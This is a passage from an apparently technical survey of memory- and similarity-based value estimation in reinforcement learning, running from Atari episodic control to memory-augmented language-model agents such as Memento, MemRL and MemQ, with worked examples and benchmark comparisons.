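Deep reinforcement learning often replaces hand-made dimensions with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each state or state-action pair. Orfanoudakis and Vergara (2026), in *SAVGO*, train one so that pairs with similar estimated values point in similar directions. They take the gap between two value estimates, divide it by a scale $\beta$ that adjusts during training, and cap the result $\Delta$ at 1. The network then learns to make the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings equal to

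$$Y = 1 - 2\Delta^\lambda$$

The target cosine falls from 1 for pairs with equal values to −1 for pairs with very different values. If the value estimates are 8 and 6, with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the target is 0.6. With $\lambda = 2$ it would be 0.92, so the network would hardly distinguish the two. In tests, $\lambda$ between about 1 and 1.5 worked best.

Neural Episodic Control uses a learned embedding to look up stored values, but SAVGO uses its embedding to improve the policy. In a given state, the agent samples an action from its policy and between 64 and 256 alternatives. It then takes a weighted average of the alternatives' estimated values, spreading 5% of the weight evenly and the rest in proportion to $e^{\cos/\rho}$. The agent updates its policy to raise this average. The temperature $\rho$ starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.05. The exponential term is 1.7 times as large for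 a cosine of 1 as for a cosine of 0.6 at the start, and about 3,000 times as large at the end.

Orfanoudakis and Vergara compared SAVGO with four standard algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, with a million steps and ten runs each. On the humanoid robot, SAVGO's best score during training averaged 7,687, against 6,330 for the next best algorithm, TQC. SAVGO also scored highest on a two-legged walker. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, TQC scored higher, with 12,114 to SAVGO's 10,545. SAVGO took about eight hours on the hardest tasks, compared with four and a half hours for TQC.

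When the researchers stopped training the embedding on value gaps, the humanoid's score fell from 7,687 to 6,241. Learning the similarity function therefore helped, but even the untrained version did about as well as TQC. When they gave all the alternatives equal weight, the score fell to 218. This drop is weaker evidence for the learned embedding than its size suggests, because with equal weights the average no longer depends on the action the policy chose and so can't indicate how to change it.

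Embeddings can also help when relevant memories look nothing like the current situation. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find hidden targets in small mazes, each with its own code. When the agent returned to a maze, the maze's code had changed, always by the same fixed transformation. Retrieving memories by the similarity of the raw codes helped little. The agent did better when it learned two functions, one to describe the current situation and one to label memories, and compared their outputs. Similarity between these outputs need not be symmetric, so the agent could learn which old code went with which new one.

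Retrieving the right memories may not be enough if the value network doesn't receive them as input. Many episodic control methods find the most similar past situations and train the value network to match their returns. Liang, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Expanded State-reward Space*, argue that this creates a mismatch, because the training signal contains information from the past but the network's input describes only the present. For example, the same state may retrieve memories with an average return of 4 on one occasion and 8 on another, but the network can output only one value for it. Liang and colleagues add the retrieved states to the input and blend their returns into the reward, which improved performance and reduced overestimation in their experiments on simulated control tasks. Their method still retrieves memories by distance after a random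 projection, which roughly preserves the original distances between states, whether or not those match differences in value.

### Similarity that confirms itself

Q-ALCOVE and SAVGO both learn similarity from value estimates that themselves depend on similarity. Jones and Cañas see this as an advantage, and write that value learning and attention learning "bootstrap off of each other". Better values improve attention, which improves the values further, but errors can reinforce each other in the same way.

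Suppose two states are worth 0 and 10, and the agent has stored both values correctly. If its similarity function is so broad that each state gets half the weight in the other's average, both estimates are 5. An agent that learned similarity from the gap between these estimates would conclude that the states are identical and keep averaging them together.

Q-ALCOVE can escape this loop because it learns from TD errors, which would be negative in one state and positive in the other. It also stores a separate number for each state before generalising. SAVGO avoids the most direct version of the loop because a separate network estimates its values without the similarity-weighted average. The average still influences the policy, which determines the data and targets from which that network learns.

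Noise in the value estimates can also distort the similarity weights, which limits how much of it averaging removes. Suppose four actions are all worth 5, but the network estimates them at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A plain average of the estimates would be 5. If the policy has chosen the action estimated at 8, and the embedding matches its targets exactly with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, SAVGO's average is 6.17 at the initial temperature and 7.85 at the final one. The average is too high because the actions with the most weight are those whose errors are closest to the chosen action's error. The effect is weaker in practice because a network won't match every target exactly. Orfanoudakis and Vergara acknowledge that severe noise in the value estimates can make the weights unreliable.

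The agent could break the loop by learning similarity from observed returns, which don't depend on its estimates. It would need enough returns to distinguish real differences from luck. If each return has a variance of 16, the difference between two single returns has a standard deviation of 5.7, so two equally valuable states will often look quite different. With eight returns from each state, the standard deviation falls to 2, and a true difference of 10 is easy to detect. But an agent in a large or continuous environment rarely visits the same state eight times, so it has to pool returns across states it already treats as similar.

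## Exemplar values in deep reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Choosing which states to pool is especially hard when a state is a screen image or a passage of text, because neither has a few obvious dimensions to compare. Researchers have built exemplar learners for both. On Atari video games, the exemplar learners learned much faster than neural networks at first, but some of the networks later overtook them. Recent agents built on language models often use the stored numbers to decide which memory to read, rather than averaging them to value an action.

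### Averaging over remembered screens

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave an agent a separate memory for each action. For every state in which it has tried the action, the memory holds the best return so far. If the current state is already in the memory, the agent uses the stored value. Otherwise it takes a plain average over the $k$ most similar states:

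$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

This is a similarity-weighted average that gives the $k$ nearest states a similarity of 1 and all others 0. On Atari games $k$ was 11, so the eleventh-nearest state counted as much as the nearest, however much further away it was.

The agent measures similarity as the distance between compressed screens, each a list of 64 numbers. In one version, each number is a random weighted sum of the pixels. In another, the numbers come from a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Neither version uses rewards to choose these numbers, so a scrolling background can put two equally good positions far apart, while a small but deadly enemy barely changes the distance.

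On five Atari games, the agent at first learned faster than three parametric agents: a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values with a neural network; a DQN with prioritised replay, which trains more often on the most informative transitions; and A3C, which trains a policy directly. Some of them later overtook it on Q\*bert and River Raid. Blundell and colleagues suggest that as the agent improved, its episodes grew longer and each brought relatively little new experience, while the networks could generalise further from past experience.

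Some of the early success came from exact recall. These games are deterministic and start from one of 30 positions, so states often recur. About 60% of the state-action pairs in Q\*bert had an exact match in memory, compared with 10% in Frostbite and River Raid. The researchers therefore tested the agent in a three-dimensional maze, where fewer than 0.1% had an exact match. It still learned quickly to collect apples, so averaging over neighbours also worked. A3C eventually caught up, however, and found a more efficient way to collect them.

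### Learning the keys

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, let rewards shape the similarity function. A neural network turns each screen into a list of numbers, its key. Each action has a memory of up to 500,000 keys $h_i$ with values $v_i$, and the estimate for a screen with key $h$ is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i k(h,h_i)\,v_i}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}$$

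The sums cover only the 50 nearest keys. Similarity falls off slowly with distance, so the agent doesn't rely on a single memory when all of them are far away. For example, with two neighbours at distances 3 and 4, the nearer one gets 64% of the weight. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 would give it 97%.

The value stored with a key is the discounted sum of the next 100 rewards plus the discounted estimate for the best action after that. If exactly the same key comes up again, the stored value moves part of the way towards the new target, so a lower target reduces it.

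The agent also trains on the difference between its estimates and their targets, which changes the network and the retrieved keys and values. If two screens look alike but lead to different returns, their shared average is wrong for both, and training pushes their keys apart. The network has to change slowly because most stored keys come from earlier versions of it. The stored values can change much faster, and a new memory affects estimates as soon as the agent stores it.

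Pritzel and colleagues compared the method with others on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, scaled so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 4 million | 36.0% | 26.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
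| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, the network with prioritised replay had overtaken both episodic methods. Neural Episodic Control stayed ahead of the older episodic method throughout, but its learned keys may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also differ in their targets, discount factors and weighting of neighbours.

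### Combining memory with a network

An agent can also use a memory to adjust a network's estimates. *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past* (2018) introduced a method of this kind, Ephemeral Value Adjustments. It trains an ordinary deep Q-network and keeps a record of the agent's trajectories. From time to time, a planning step combines some of these trajectories with the network's estimates and puts the results in a small value buffer. The agent then acts on a mixture:

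$$Q(s,a) = \lambda\,Q_\theta(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,Q_{NP}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $Q_{NP}$ is the estimate from the planning step. Suppose $Q_\theta$ is 4 for some action, but in a recorded trajectory that action gives a reward of 1 and the next state leads straight to a reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q_{NP}$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent can act on a value of 7 without waiting for many small updates to the network. However, half of any error in $Q_{NP}$ also carries over into the combined value.

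Later tests on simulated robots were less favourable to episodic memory. *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) compared EMAC, a 2021 method that adds episodic memory to a policy-learning algorithm, with SAC, a standard algorithm without it. EMAC's best average return was lower than SAC's on three of four robots, including the four-legged Ant (833 against 4,175), but higher on the two-legged Walker2d (4,538 against 4,103). The algorithms differ in more than memory, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

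Miao attributes EMAC's poor results to the many short, failed episodes early in training. Miao's method stores the last steps before each fall and steers the robot away from similar states and actions. Adding this method to SAC raised SAC's best average return on all four robots. Remembering bad outcomes can therefore help even when the agent has few good ones to copy.

### Averaging values over text

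A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. An agent built on one can read a description of its situation and write an action or a plan. Developers can adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training its parameters further, but this takes a lot of computation and may damage its existing abilities. They can also leave the model unchanged and give the agent a memory.

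Yan and colleagues apply almost the same formula as Neural Episodic Control to text. BERT, a small language model with fixed parameters, turns the description of a state and action into an embedding $f(s,a)$. The value estimate is the average, weighted by inverse distance, of the best returns for the 20 nearest stored pairs. Because the embedding includes the action, experience with one action can affect the estimate for another with a similar description.

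This method, Mem-Q, clearly beat a DQN on Overcooked, a kitchen game in which the agent prepares and delivers dishes. It learned faster when it averaged over more neighbours. But the salad task has only about 1,000 possible state-action pairs, so an agent can soon store them all. A memory limited to 100 pairs also beat the DQN, which is better evidence that the averages were useful.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, neither Mem-Q nor the DQN could solve the tasks alone. An agent can have up to 50 actions to choose from at each step and gets a reward only when it completes the task. Until it first succeeds, every stored return is 0, so every average is 0 whatever the similarity function. The estimates became useful once a language model proposed 5 or 10 actions and the agent chose among them by value.

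Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, use values to choose between memories instead of actions. Memento is an agent for research tasks that involve searching the web and using other tools. Each case in its memory holds an earlier task, the plan the agent made for it, and whether the plan succeeded. The agent retrieves cases, and a language model with fixed parameters reads them before it writes a new plan. The value of using case $c$ for task $s$ is

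$$Q(s,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_c} k_\theta(s,s_i)\,Q_i}{\sum_{j \in D_c} k_\theta(s,s_j)}$$

where $D_c$ contains the earlier occasions on which the agent retrieved the same case. Suppose an old plan for finding flight prices helped with two tasks but not with a third, so the stored values are 1, 1 and 0. If the new task has similarities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to these three, the estimate is 0.4. The plan has usually helped, but it failed on the task most like the new one. The agent chooses each case with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ leads to more varied choices.

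The similarity function $k_\theta$ is itself a network that can learn from errors. For a target $y$, gradient descent raises the similarity between $s$ and $s_i$ if the product

$$\big(y - Q(s,c)\big)\big(Q_i - Q(s,c)\big)$$

is positive. Foster and Jones's rule for attention weights contains the same product. In Memento, though, the change applies to a pair of tasks instead of raising a memory's influence everywhere. Two tasks can therefore become more similar because the same case helped with both, even if their wording differs.

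However, the agent that Zhou and colleagues tested doesn't use this average. They treat planning as a single decision rewarded by success or failure, so there is no later value to estimate. A two-layer network learns to predict whether a case will lead to success on a task, and the agent retrieves the cases with the highest predictions. A simpler version retrieves the most similar cases without estimating their values. Memento's results are therefore evidence for retrieving useful cases, but they don't test the kernel average.

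### Choosing a memory instead of averaging

Stored returns can be averaged, but there is no comparable way to average two plans or scripts. An agent whose memory contains text for a language model to read therefore has to choose which text to retrieve. Similarity and value can both affect this choice without the agent averaging any values.

| Agent | Role of similarity | Role of stored or learned values |
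|---|---|---|
| Neural Episodic Control, Mem-Q | Weights an average | The average estimates an action's value |
| Memento with a kernel | Weights an average | The average estimates a case's value |
| Memento as tested with learned values | No separate role | A network's predictions rank the cases |
| Agentic Episodic Control | Finds one nearest state | Returns decide which action to store |
| MemRL, MemQ | Filters memories and contributes to their scores | Values help rank the remaining memories |

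*Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single nearest neighbour. A language model rewrites each observation to emphasise what matters for the goal, and a fixed text encoder turns the result into an embedding. For each state, the memory keeps only the action with the highest return so far. The agent finds the stored state with the greatest cosine similarity to the current one and copies its action. After retrieval, the stored return no longer affects the decision, and no other neighbours can outweigh a misleading one.

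The agent retrieves a memory only when the language model estimates that the choice of action could greatly affect the outcome. Otherwise the model chooses an action itself, using a record of the places the agent has visited. Retrieving a memory at every step lowered the success rate on all three tasks that Yang and colleagues tested.

They also checked directly whether similar states called for the same action, using 300 states, 100 for each of three best actions. With the rewritten descriptions, a state's nearest neighbour had the same best action more than 95% of the time. This strongly supports the similarity function, though the states came from small grid worlds in which the agent follows simple instructions.

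### Similar text, different usefulness

A request to list old log files may differ by only one word from a request to delete them, but a script written for one would be wrong for the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemRL* that ordinary retrieval assumes similar memories are useful, whereas solutions often depend on details of a particular environment. A remembered procedure may match the opening instruction and still fail several steps later.

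MemRL stores each experience with a description of the task it came from and a number for its usefulness. The agent first discards memories whose task descriptions are too different from the current task and keeps up to 5 or 10 of the most similar. It then scores each remaining memory $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{\text{sim}}_i + \lambda\,\hat Q_i$$

The hats mark similarities and values that the agent has rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates. The language model reads the three or five memories with the highest scores.

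Suppose three candidate memories have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores are −0.08, 0.46 and −0.38, so the second memory ranks highest. Ranking by similarity alone would have favoured the first memory, although it had seldom helped. The similarity-weighted average of the three values is 0.38, but the agent couldn't use this number to choose between the memories.

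After the task, the value of every memory that the model read moves towards the reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.3\,(r - Q)$$

A new memory starts at 0, so three uses that each earn a reward of 1 raise its value to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. The update does not use bootstrapping. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed task and memory, the value converges on average to the expected reward, and its variance is at most about 18% of the variance of a single reward.

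In practice, MemRL stores one value per memory and uses it for every task that passes the similarity filter. If a script succeeds on 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and the agent uses it equally often for both, the script's value will settle around 0.5. This is a form of smoothing bias. Memento's kernel average could give the script a different value for each kind of task if its similarity function distinguished between them.

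The values can also reflect how hard the tasks were. A memory that the agent retrieves only for easy tasks will gain a high value even if it contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 21.5% for memories in the lowest range of values to 88.1% for those in the highest. The values therefore predict success, but this result does not show how much of it the memories caused.

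### Passing credit between memories

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds the bootstrapping that MemRL leaves out; the groups behind the two papers overlap. Suppose memory A helps an agent solve a task, and the agent summarises the solution as memory B. If B later helps with another task, MemRL credits only B, although A helped produce it. MemQ records which memories the agent had retrieved when it created each new one, so it can also give some credit to A.

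For each memory $m$ that the model reads, the TD error is

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the memory the agent makes from this task. The new memory starts with the average value of the memories that the model read. The error also passes back to earlier memories, multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^d$ for a memory $d$ links back. This $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit fades and isn't the $\lambda$ in MemRL's score.

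For example, if the model reads only B, which has a value of 0.5, the new memory also starts at 0.5. If the reward is 1 and $\gamma = \lambda = 0.5$, the TD error is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. B's update is based on the full error, and A's is based on a quarter of it, or 0.19. MemQ averages these updates with others from the same pass through the tasks and limits their size.

The record shows only that the model read A before the agent wrote B, so A gets the credit even if it was irrelevant. Passing credit back still seems to help. When Liao and colleagues applied each error only to the memories the model had just read, the success rate on held-out tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 4.4 points on BFCL, a test of using software tools.

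### Tests of similarity and value

MemQ also filters memories by similarity before ranking them by a weighted sum of similarity and value. Liao and colleagues tested each part of the ranking separately, keeping the filter in place. The success rates on held-out tasks were:

| Ranking after the filter | LiveCodeBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| Similarity only | 42.9% | 56.8% |
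| Value only | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| Similarity and value | 51.4% | 62.4% |

Ranking by similarity alone did no better than having no memory. Ranking by value alone did slightly better, and combining the two did best on both benchmarks. The differences on LiveCodeBench are uncertain because repeated runs of the combined version had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

MemRL's test on operating-system tasks showed a similar pattern. Equal weights for similarity and value worked best. With similarity alone, progress levelled off because the agent couldn't filter out memories that looked relevant but didn't help. With value alone, performance was unstable. The initial filter matters too. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, tasks the agent had solved before made up 4.1% of its failures on average, rising to 7.3% without the filter and the rescaling of scores.

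Memento's results suggest a smaller benefit from learned values. Zhou and colleagues ran three versions for five rounds on a collection of question-answering tasks. The final scores were 84.5% without case memory, 84.9% with retrieval by similarity, and 85.4% with learned values. In a separate test on these tasks, memory raised the score from 72.2% to 80.4%, so its benefit varied a lot between tests.

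Retrieving more cases helped Memento only up to a point. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one, rose from 59.9 with no cases to 63.6 with one and 64.5 with four, then slipped to 63.9 with 32. A weighted average can give a barely relevant exemplar a tiny weight, but a language model has no such fixed weights for the cases it reads, and irrelevant ones may worsen its answers.

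### When no stored case is close

Neural Episodic Control always averages the 50 nearest keys, even if all of them are far away. Memento likewise retrieves a fixed number of cases with no minimum similarity. MemRL and MemQ retrieve only memories whose similarity reaches a threshold. If no memory qualifies, the language model attempts the task without one. This is a reasonable default because the model's training already provides a good deal of information about many tasks. Agentic Episodic Control chooses a random action if it consults its memory and finds no match.

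The right threshold depends on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues set MemRL's threshold so that about a fifth of the task pairs in each benchmark would be similar enough to exceed it. This gave 0.62 for ALFWorld and 0.25 for HLE, whose questions have little in common. An agent in a new environment can't set the threshold this way until it has seen a good sample of tasks.

A threshold can also keep unrelated memories apart. When Zhang and colleagues merged the memories of an operating-system agent and a database agent, the success rate stayed at 96.0% on database tasks and fell from 78.8% to 78.4% on operating-system tasks.

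Retrieval from other tasks helped little on HLE. MemRL solved 60.6% of the questions at least once over ten passes, while a version that used only feedback from earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0%. Memory raised the single-pass success rate from 35.7% to 57.0%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to memorising solutions to individual questions.

Memorisation may also explain why Qwen3-235B's score on HLE rose from 15.0% to 53.1% when they gave it the memories that Gemini-3-pro had built up on the same benchmark. They take this as evidence that the memories contain general ways of solving problems. But the study lists no held-out HLE questions, so Qwen3-235B probably had access to solutions to the questions it was tested on.

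### Unfamiliar tasks

Held-out tasks are a better measure of generalisation. The table gives average success rates on tasks the agents had not seen before, when they could use their memories. MemP, another memory method, turns past successes into step-by-step procedures.

| Study | No memory | Retrieval by similarity | MemP | MemRL | MemQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, four sets of tasks | 70.9% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 79.4% | – |
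| Liao and colleagues, five sets of tasks | 48.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 56.2% |

In the first study, plain retrieval by similarity provided about two thirds of MemRL's improvement over having no memory. The advantage of learned values varied between tasks. In the second study, MemRL did worse than plain retrieval on LiveCodeBench. On DSBench, a set of data-science tasks, both methods did worse than an agent without memory. MemQ had the highest average on every benchmark, though often by a small margin.

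High scores on repeated tasks do not always carry over to new ones. On GPQA, a set of science questions, MemQ scored 98.5% on questions it had practised but 61.7% on new ones, less than a percentage point above the best alternative. Liao and colleagues suggest that procedures from earlier tasks help less when a question depends mainly on the model's own knowledge and reasoning.

Memories can transfer better when tasks share a structure. Memento stored cases from four question-answering datasets and improved by 4.7 to 9.6 points on three other datasets with different styles of question. Yang and colleagues tested an agent in a grid world on two tasks, going to objects and picking them up. On the first task, the agent succeeded 75% of the time using memories from the second, compared with 83% using memories from the first. On the second task, it succeeded 39% of the time using memories from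 the first, compared with 52% using memories from the second.

### Memory compared with fine-tuning

Agentic Episodic Control did better than GLAM, a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, on four of five grid-world tasks after 70,000 frames. The largest gap was on a task that involved unlocking a door, where it succeeded 95% of the time and GLAM 1%. GLAM did better at going to an object, with 91% against 84%. The pattern was the same with objects that neither agent had seen in training. But Agentic Episodic Control also uses a 32-billion-parameter language model to describe states and choose many of its actions, so its advantage can't be attributed to its memory alone.

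Memento's comparison with fine-tuned agents has a similar problem. Its F1 score was 66.6, while the best fine-tuned agent scored 51.8, but Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are much more capable than that agent's 7-billion-parameter model. Even without case memory, Memento scored 59.9. The 2026 studies of MemRL and MemQ compare only methods that leave the language model unchanged, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on the same experience would work better.

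Yan and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using one base model on one class of ALFWorld tasks. In their full method, the agent stores state-action pairs and their returns, and periodically fine-tunes the language model to imitate the stored actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. They then tested the model and the memory separately and together. When the memory was used, the model proposed 5, 10, 15 or 20 actions and the similarity-weighted averages guided the choice among them, so the table gives a range.

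| Agent | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 19% |
| Original model with memory values | 65–85% | 22–35% |
| Fine-tuned model | 85% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned model with memory values | 95–100% | 62–81% |

On familiar tasks, the memory values alone came close to fine-tuning and at best matched it. On unfamiliar tasks, they added at most 16 points to the original model's success rate, while fine-tuning added 40. When the fine-tuned model proposed the actions, the memory values added as many as 22 points on unfamiliar tasks. The averaged values are only used to choose among the actions that the model proposes, so they can't help if none of those actions is good.
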